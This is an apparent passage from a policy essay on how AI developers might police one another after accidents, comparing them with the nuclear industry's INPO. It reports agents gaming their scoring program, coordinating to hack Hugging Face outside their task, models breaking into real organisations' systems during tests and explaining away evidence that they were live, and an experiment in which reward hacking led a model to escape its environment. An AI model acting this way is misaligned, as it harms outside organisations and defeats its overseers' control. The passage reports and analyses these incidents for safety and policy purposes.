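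The agents were mostly looking for information about the program that would score them, so they could trick it. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the program would check how they had got the hidden data. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway to help the others. Of the 533 agents using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, though OpenAI found a few that refused.

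The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents messaging each other, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training, so its report doesn't establish whether a competitor's models would have done the same. Because the records were so long, the researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

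OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident only partly fits the definition of a serious accident used here. OpenAI's precautions failed, and everyone could see whose models were responsible, but these agents were not close to hurting anyone. Amodei was more worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

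### Other developers had incidents too

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left them online. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. After a wider search, Anthropic raised the number of incidents from three to four.

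A third set of incidents took place at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had run cybersecurity tests 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic has confirmed that its Claude Mythos 5 model was involved. The institute had deliberately given that model internet access. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

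Less serious misbehaviour was more widespread. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Google and Meta may therefore have avoided the summer's worst headlines but still had incidents of their own.

In July, Anthropic stressed that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. It thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. A company that expected customers to compare it with a competitor would have good reason to draw this distinction. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor security, but it also blamed the models, which had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

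The same post describes an experiment on what causes such faults. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks it could cheat at, then put it into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. OpenAI had independently found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

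These results support Amodei's claim that developers share weaknesses, since any developer that trains models by rewarding success can end up rewarding cheating. They also suggest that a developer can reduce the problem by checking its training tasks, so well-informed customers would have reason to prefer one developer to another. Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause.

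### What the accident cost OpenAI

The harm to OpenAI itself gives a baseline for judging the harm to its competitors. OpenAI paused the part of its newest models' training that works by trial and reward, and moved staff to security and safety. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research as significant but gave no figure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

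OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The July accident probably contributed to those requirements, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's own test results.

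The delay to OpenAI's listing is weaker evidence. On 11 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that this would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Techzine reported then that Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion, and that the finance chief had already told staff to expect a listing in 2027. The Decoder added that technology shares were volatile, OpenAI was making heavy losses, and the number of ChatGPT users had stalled. Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, but it was also a more attractive reason to give in public than the financial ones.

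Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI, fell 13 per cent in a day on the June news. The fall had nothing to do with safety, but it suggests that a serious accident at OpenAI might hurt its investors before it hurt its competitors.

OpenAI itself seems to have recovered quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its value in late November at about $1.25 trillion, well above the figure Altman had insisted on in June. It might have been worth more without the accident, but if investors can't see the damage to the company responsible, they are unlikely to see the much smaller effect on its competitors. Barnett and King's rule for selecting chemical accidents to study would have excluded the Hugging Face incident as too minor.

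### The cost to Anthropic's research

The clearest harm to another developer was the disruption of Anthropic's research. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding suspicious records. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some remained paused until staff could check it by hand.

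OpenAI's accident prompted this work by alerting Anthropic that its own tests might be unsafe, which they were. This wasn't spillover in the usual sense, because customers hadn't turned against Anthropic and no regulator had ordered it to stop. The work held up some kinds of research at Anthropic for several weeks, but may have prevented a worse accident there later. Unlike the near miss at Davis-Besse, OpenAI's accident served as a warning to others.

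Anthropic had also been slowing some of its work before the summer. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month so that it could repair them, and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams put most new features on hold. Anyone comparing its spring and autumn output could easily blame OpenAI's accident for delays Anthropic had chosen earlier.

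The pauses did not keep either company from the frontier for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Epoch AI, a research group, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The two companies' best models have the same score in Parekh's comparison.

### Sales at OpenAI's competitors

Anthropic's sales did not visibly suffer, although they should have if the accident had made business customers distrust AI in general. Its revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in July to September, the quarter in which all these incidents became public, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year, about a fifth more than its average rate in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports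 $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's rate at about $70 billion.

These figures fit the view that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's trouble, but they don't show it. Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI in business customers in April, three months before the accident. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* also describes Anthropic executives reassuring investors that autumn because revenue growth had slowed. If many customers had left OpenAI for Anthropic, growth should have risen. A general loss of trust in AI would have slowed it, but so would many other things, including Anthropic's size. Growth of 45 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, which is hard for a company that large to sustain.

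An effect of realistic size would not show up in these sales figures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 45 per cent, from about $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. If the accident had raised or lowered the second figure by 1 per cent, growth would have been about 46 or 44 per cent. The average chemical accident cost competitors less than 1 per cent of their value. The sales figures therefore rule out a collapse in demand for AI, but not an effect of that size.

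Google's figures are even less informative, because a yearly comparison can't show whether anything changed in July. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier.

While OpenAI's Altman was calling it a bad time to go public, Anthropic went ahead with its prospectus, and Parekh's comparison in late November puts its public market value at about $1.2 trillion. Investors would not have paid that much if they thought OpenAI's accident had ruined the whole industry's prospects. They may have believed that Anthropic was safer, or that neither company's accident mattered much to its profits.

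### Public opinion and Congress

Opinion polls in the autumn showed widespread unease about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

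These results don't show that the public blames every developer for what OpenAI's models did. The pollsters asked about AI as a whole, so respondents couldn't say that they trusted one developer more than another. A single poll also can't show that the incidents changed opinion. Showing that would require answers to the same question from before July, and some way to separate the effect of the incidents from other causes of unease, such as the fear of losing jobs.

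AI companies' staff also responded as if the problem belonged to the whole industry. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged Washington to support an international system for slowing AI down. The signatories included people at Google and Meta, which a slowdown would also affect, whether or not anyone blamed them for the summer's incidents. However, Axios traces the demand for government action to several events. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and in June it called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. OpenAI's accident came third, and the petition might have attracted many signatures without it.

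On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The accident gave the sponsors a vivid example for a bill they had already written, so the case is less like what happened to nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island than it first appears.

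The Trump administration had also begun to intervene before the accident. In June it asked OpenAI to severely restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to Techzine. The administration's September safety accord, which came after the accident, is somewhat better evidence of spillover because it set the same expectations for every company that signed, though it required little of them.

### The European Commission's inquiries

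The European Union responded more narrowly. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

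The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For Anthropic, that would be about $2.4 billion at its October sales rate, although its sales over the past year were lower because it had been growing so fast.

These inquiries concern the two companies that had disclosed break-ins by their own models. The reports mention no inquiry into Google or Meta. So far, developers with no publicised incident of their own have not had to answer for one at OpenAI. In this respect the Commission has acted more like California's regulator after the Cruise accident than like the NRC in 1979.

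Without OpenAI's accident, Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for some time, because the organisations it was able to reach had not noticed that its models had broken in. The Commission would also have had less reason to question Anthropic. OpenAI's accident therefore led to legal trouble for Anthropic, but only because Anthropic investigated itself and published the results. If the Commission punishes Anthropic severely, other developers may conclude that it is safer not to investigate their own models.

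The Commission's interpretation of the law could still hurt other developers. The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the Commission establishes that reading, it will apply to Google's unreleased models as much as to OpenAI's. This would be the kind of spillover that American utilities experienced after 1979.

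### What a cleaner test would need

The main difficulty in learning from 2026 is that hardly any developers were uninvolved. Anthropic had incidents of its own, and METR had recorded misbehaviour at every major developer. If Anthropic lost customers in August, they might have been reacting to OpenAI's accident or to Anthropic's incidents. AI was also improving unusually fast. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Better models attract customers and frighten voters, so they could have produced both the growth in sales and the demands for regulation even if no model had attacked Hugging Face.

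The comparison was cleaner only between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility, and 30 July, when Anthropic published its own incidents. During that time the public knew of a major break-in by just one developer's models. Economists could use Ramp's spending data to compare those nine days with the weeks before. But many businesses have contracts that last for months, and few would change supplier in nine days over an attack on somebody else.

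A better test would follow individual customers for several months. Suppose a competitor gains 40 customers a week from another developer and 100 a week who have never paid for AI before. After that developer has an accident, the weekly figures become 60 and 70. The competitor has gained 20 customers a week through substitution and lost 30 through spillover, for a net loss of 10. Total sales would show only the net loss, and a new model or a price cut might hide even that. Researchers would have to allow for both, ideally by comparing customers who had heard about the accident with similar customers who had not.

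Share prices would help too, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, and AI is only part of the business at companies such as Google's owner. Nobody could therefore repeat the airline or chemical studies on the developers most concerned. Once a developer's shares are publicly traded, economists can measure how investors react to an accident at a competitor. They would still need several accidents, because a single reaction could easily be due to other news.

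Even a perfect study of the July 2026 accident might be a poor guide to how a disaster would affect other developers. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the protections built into ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that those protections can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it during the same test. Customers could therefore reasonably see the accident as a problem in OpenAI's laboratory rather than in the product. They would find that much harder to believe if a model sold to the public had disabled a hospital.

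Politicians are also likely to react differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report an accident only if it happened outside structured testing and met conditions such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control. The bill cites the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would not have required OpenAI to report it, because the attack began in a test.

A larger accident could also harm other developers through the financial markets, which the incidents of 2026 barely disturbed. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. If an accident made investors doubt those expectations, all developers would find it harder to raise money for chips and data centres, even those winning customers from the company at fault.

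## Whether competitors will police one another

The utilities that set up INPO rarely competed for customers, so they could inspect one another's plants without losing sales. AI developers compete for customers, staff and capital. Even if an accident at one would harm the others, they might not accept a policing body, because it would cost money, delay products and let competitors see how each company works. Two later changes in the nuclear industry give some idea of how competition affects such a body: many states opened their electricity markets from the 1990s on, and new companies with no experience of running a plant are now designing reactors.

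### INPO after electricity markets opened

From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold or transferred almost half of America's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive wholesale markets. The new owners could not pass the cost of extra maintenance on to their customers, as a regulated utility usually could, so they had more reason to cut corners and to resent a body that told them to spend more.

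INPO kept its members all the same. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it today. The inspections and grades that the National Commission described in 2011 took place more than a decade after the first of these sales. Safety does not seem to have suffered either. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that had been sold with reactors that had not, and found that safety got no worse after a sale and improved on some measures.

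A policing body can survive competition, but nuclear operators competed only mildly. Even after electricity markets opened, an operator gained little when another's reactor stopped. Buyers in a wholesale market can't tell a nuclear plant's electricity from a coal plant's, so they don't leave one reactor's owner for another after an accident. A reactor also normally runs at full power, so its owner has little more to sell when another reactor stops. The owner may get a better price for a while, but so do all the companies that burn gas or coal. An AI developer can at least hope to win a large share of a competitor's customers.

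INPO's advice also saves its members money. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An owner that earns money only when its reactor runs may value this reliability more than a regulated utility did, so competition could even have strengthened INPO.

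Some safety work is also in an AI developer's commercial interest. Better containment would have saved OpenAI the weeks of research it lost after its models attacked Hugging Face. But longer testing of a finished model delays its release, and the developer may lose sales to competitors that release sooner. INPO, the nuclear operators' safety body, has faced less of this conflict between safety and sales.

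### Reactor companies that have not joined

By April 2026, dozens of companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, wanted to build new kinds of reactor, and several were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new designs, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman has supported, told Camacho that it hoped to join as early as 2026. Three more said that they might later take part in INPO's programmes, and the other four didn't say whether they would. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the undecided companies, thought it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

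These companies probably have more to fear from someone else's accident than the established utilities do. A plant that has run for forty years would probably keep running after an accident in another state, whereas a company that has not yet sold any electricity might lose its investors and its chance of a licence. If this fear were enough to make companies join a policing body, these companies should have been the first to join. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, explained to Camacho that they are businesses trying to make money, and they question anything that doesn't contribute directly to that. Newcomers have not seen how INPO improves efficiency, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape.

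Place said that INPO had 11 suppliers in its programme, confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and early talks with five more. Together these made up most of the leading companies in the new market, though INPO had not spoken to some of those in the pilot programme. These figures deserve only limited weight, because most of the companies have no plant for INPO to inspect and its methods were developed around large reactors of a few types.

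Insurance may lead the remaining newcomers to join INPO. Insurers consider INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, so a company that can ignore INPO while designing its reactor may find that harder once it needs a policy. If the newcomers join at that point, it will support the view that companies police one another because insurers require it.

The nuclear regulator, the NRC, is relying more on INPO. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. A newcomer that stayed outside INPO could therefore have less supervision, from both the regulator and its peers, than any American operator has had since 1979.

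### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have had to a common body. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it, as utilities fund INPO. It supports safety research and publishes advice on topics such as model testing, and since 2025 its members have had an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they discover. It has no inspectors and gives no grades. A developer that lost its membership could keep selling its models, and no insurer would ask why it had left.

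The Forum had little chance to prove itself in the summer of 2026. Anthropic seems to have had no private warning before OpenAI's public announcement, but OpenAI had learned only a day earlier that its models were responsible. A body like INPO might have asked about the messages that agents were exchanging in May, though OpenAI's staff did not yet understand what those messages meant.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew lessons for the Forum from two industries. Aviation is the better guide to what competitors will accept, because airlines compete for the same passengers yet police one another more than AI developers do. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, requires its members to pass a regular safety audit and publishes a register of the airlines that have passed. American airlines also pool records of near misses through a programme that the Federal Aviation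 Administration sponsors. The programme removes the airline's name from the records it shares, and the regulator has agreed not to use them to punish anyone.

Both arrangements make it hard for one airline to use another's failings to win passengers. An airline is either on the register or off it, so nobody can advertise a higher score. INPO gets a similar result by keeping its grades from the public. AI developers would find this harder to copy. Removing names works when dozens of airlines contribute, but with five or six developers, the others could often guess whose model had misbehaved. And a developer such as Anthropic, which presents safety as a reason to choose its products, would lose some of that advantage by agreeing never to mention how its competitors had done.

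### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers have also made their own safety promises, and some have said they might relax them if a competitor did not match them. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed for lower safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

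A company that fears being the only careful one has good reason to want such a clause, but it usually can't see what safeguards its competitors use, especially on models they have not released. The earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test their models shows why this matters. The table gives a developer's yearly result, including its expected losses from accidents and the sales it wins or loses.

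| | Competitor tests | Competitor skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | −2 | −7 |
| Developer skips testing | +1 | −4 |

If each of two developers gains by skipping tests whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested, they face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test doesn't change these payoffs, so a selfish developer will break its promise.

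Suppose instead that each promises to test for as long as the other does, over five years. One of them secretly stops. Until the other finds out, the cheat gets +1 a year instead of −2, a gain of 3 a year. Once the other finds out and also stops testing, the cheat gets −4 a year, which is 2 a year worse than if both had kept testing. If nobody finds out, the cheat gains 15 over the five years. If outside inspectors report it after a month, it gains 0.25 and then loses about 9.8. With these numbers, the cheat comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than two years.

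Inspection also protects the developer that keeps its word. While the other developer cheats, the honest one gets −7 a year, compared with the −4 it would get by skipping tests too. It might lose 15 over five years if it relied on a promise alone, but only 0.25 if inspectors reported the cheating within a month. Many companies could reasonably take that smaller risk even though they would be foolish to take the larger one.

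The calculation depends on the race lasting a long time. If both developers expected it to end in two months, a month of cheating would be worthwhile even if it were certain to be discovered, because the cheat would gain 0.25 and lose only about 0.17. If a developer expected the leader to gain a permanent advantage by using AI to help build its successors, it might think a short head start was worth any later penalty.

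A clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor does so may deter the competitor. If it doesn't, the penalty is perverse, because the honest developer punishes the cheat by dropping its own tests, which makes an accident more likely at both companies. INPO and the utilities' insurer, by contrast, put pressure on the owner of the badly run plant without making other plants less safe.

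### From a petition to Amodei's plan

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of July 2026, described much the same dilemma. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for help developing the technical means and institutions that a slowdown would require, but not for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice president responsible for AI safety. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

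The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel trapped in a race. They worried that AI would improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They didn't mention an accident at a competitor, so the statement isn't evidence that they expect to suffer from one. Signing didn't commit a company to anything, although one signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

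Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.
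3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others are complying.

He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so, but he doesn't want training to stop. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. This is a sensible place to begin. Letting outsiders watch harms a company much less than delaying its products, so Anthropic doesn't risk the −7 result in the testing example by going first. Once evaluators are in place at several companies, they can check the promises made in the second step.

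By 15 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already backed the call to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But a chief executive risks little by agreeing that the industry should slow down. A better sign of whether they meant it would be how many of them give access to evaluators whose findings could embarrass them.

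### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the companies were already discussing something closer to INPO. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published by The Information, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the talks began before Amodei published his essay. The Straits Times traces the idea to Hassabis, who in July called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected it to need a lot of money, mostly from the industry, to pay for expensive staff and computing power.

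Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, and in September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

The fullest published summary of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already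 does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

It is much less clear what SAFA could do to a developer that failed. Stan reports that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. SAFA would have neither the compulsory membership nor the government backing that give FINRA its power over brokers. Expulsion from a voluntary body hurts a company only if it needs to be a member, as nuclear operators in practice need INPO membership to get insurance. SAFA could gain some of that power if insurers or large business customers required audits by SAFA-certified auditors.

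SAFA's small size would be another difficulty. INPO could have condemned one of its twenty-six utilities and kept the support of the other twenty-five. If SAFA starts with three members and condemns one, it loses a third of its membership and perhaps a third of its money. The remaining two would also be best placed to take the condemned company's customers, which would give that company some reason to call their judgement self-interested. Independent leaders might make this easier to handle. The working group discussed outsiders such as Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for the top posts, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

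The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

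The developers have made little visible progress since September. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman offered what the company called "a starting point for shared AI safety standards", which suggests that the developers had not yet agreed on any. They also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they evidently hope to agree on standards without competing less.

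### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has moved faster. It had no deadlines when six companies signed it on 29 September, but on 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

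These obligations are modest but real, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Mascellino writes that under the accord, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. A developer with a bad audit therefore has to explain itself only to its own directors, whereas at INPO it would have to explain itself to its competitors' chief executives.

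SAFA is supposed to certify auditors, but the companies have to hire theirs by the end of December, when SAFA may not yet exist. They will therefore pick auditors before agreeing on what standard auditors must meet, and it may later be awkward for SAFA to reject a firm that one of its founders already uses.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Are members graded? | Who learns the result | What happens to a member that fails |
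|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO and the utilities' insurer | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities | Yes, from 1 to 5 | The other chief executives, and the NRC if the problem is serious | Pressure from the others, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Conditional safety policies | The developer itself | No | Whoever the developer tells | Competitors may lower their own safeguards |
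| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| First step of Amodei's plan | Outside evaluators based at the company | Not proposed | Depends on what the evaluators may report | Nothing, unless a government requires the step |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Not proposed | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No | The company's own board | Nothing formal |

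So far, no AI developer has the power to inspect or grade another, publish what it finds, or expel another from an industry group in a way that would harm the expelled company. Nuclear utilities set up INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, but nothing that happened to AI developers in 2026 was as frightening or expensive as that accident.

Congress may impose the penalties that the companies have not. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast they increase their models' abilities. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures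 would not take effect for 18 months. The other two would leave the checking to independent organisations, so auditors certified by SAFA could gain an official role.

In the testing example, skipping tests makes a developer 3 a year better off whether or not its competitor tests. A law of this kind would make testing the better choice in both cases if a developer that skipped were certain to be fined more than 3 a year. Unlike a conditional promise, the fine would fall only on the developer that skipped.

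It would also give a body like SAFA the kind of support INPO needed from the NRC at Peach Bottom. SAFA's founders seem to have understood this, since they asked for federal oversight first. They may also have wanted the government to bind Meta and others outside the group, which could otherwise skip the tests SAFA's members were paying for.

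## Developers that no shared body reaches

Some companies will stay outside any safety body that AI developers set up. An outsider's accident could damage the members, which gives the members a reason to help outsiders become safer. But members also have a reason to keep outsiders weak, because an outsider can win their customers while they hold back a product for testing. INPO's members did not face this conflict, because every American operator belonged to INPO and operators in distant countries such as China could not sell electricity in the United States.

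In the four-firm example, each developer expected to lose 2.0 a year from its own accidents and 1.2 from the others'. A joint body that halved the risk at all four would save each of them 1.6 a year, before running costs. Suppose a fifth developer stays outside the body and has a 4 per cent chance of an accident each year, and that an accident there would harm each member as much as an accident at another member. The outsider's accidents would cost each member an expected 0.8 a year, which the body can't reduce. The members would still gain from policing one another if testing didn't reduce their sales. But if testing delayed their products and the outsider took business worth more than 1.6 a year from each of them, they would do better without the body.

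### How far behind Chinese developers are

No Chinese company signed the White House accord or is helping to plan SAFA. How much companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could gain from American restraint depends on how close they already are to American developers.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That estimate is almost a year old, and if AI has improved much faster since the summer, as Amodei says, a seven-month gap now means a bigger difference in ability than it used to.

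The gap in computing power is much wider. In a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient of a frontier model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper forecasts that chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

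Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close anyway because they get American chips through smugglers or rent them in foreign data centres, and because they train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is known as distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company said in July that distillation was rapidly closing the gap. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in saying this. Reuters reported in November that an American official also considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

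A new American rule could widen the gap. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It may keep some access, because the US government can grant licences and smugglers may find other routes. Huawei's chips are also becoming more useful. DeepSeek said in December that they already handled a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models, which may free other chips for training.

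### Slowing down by the length of the lead

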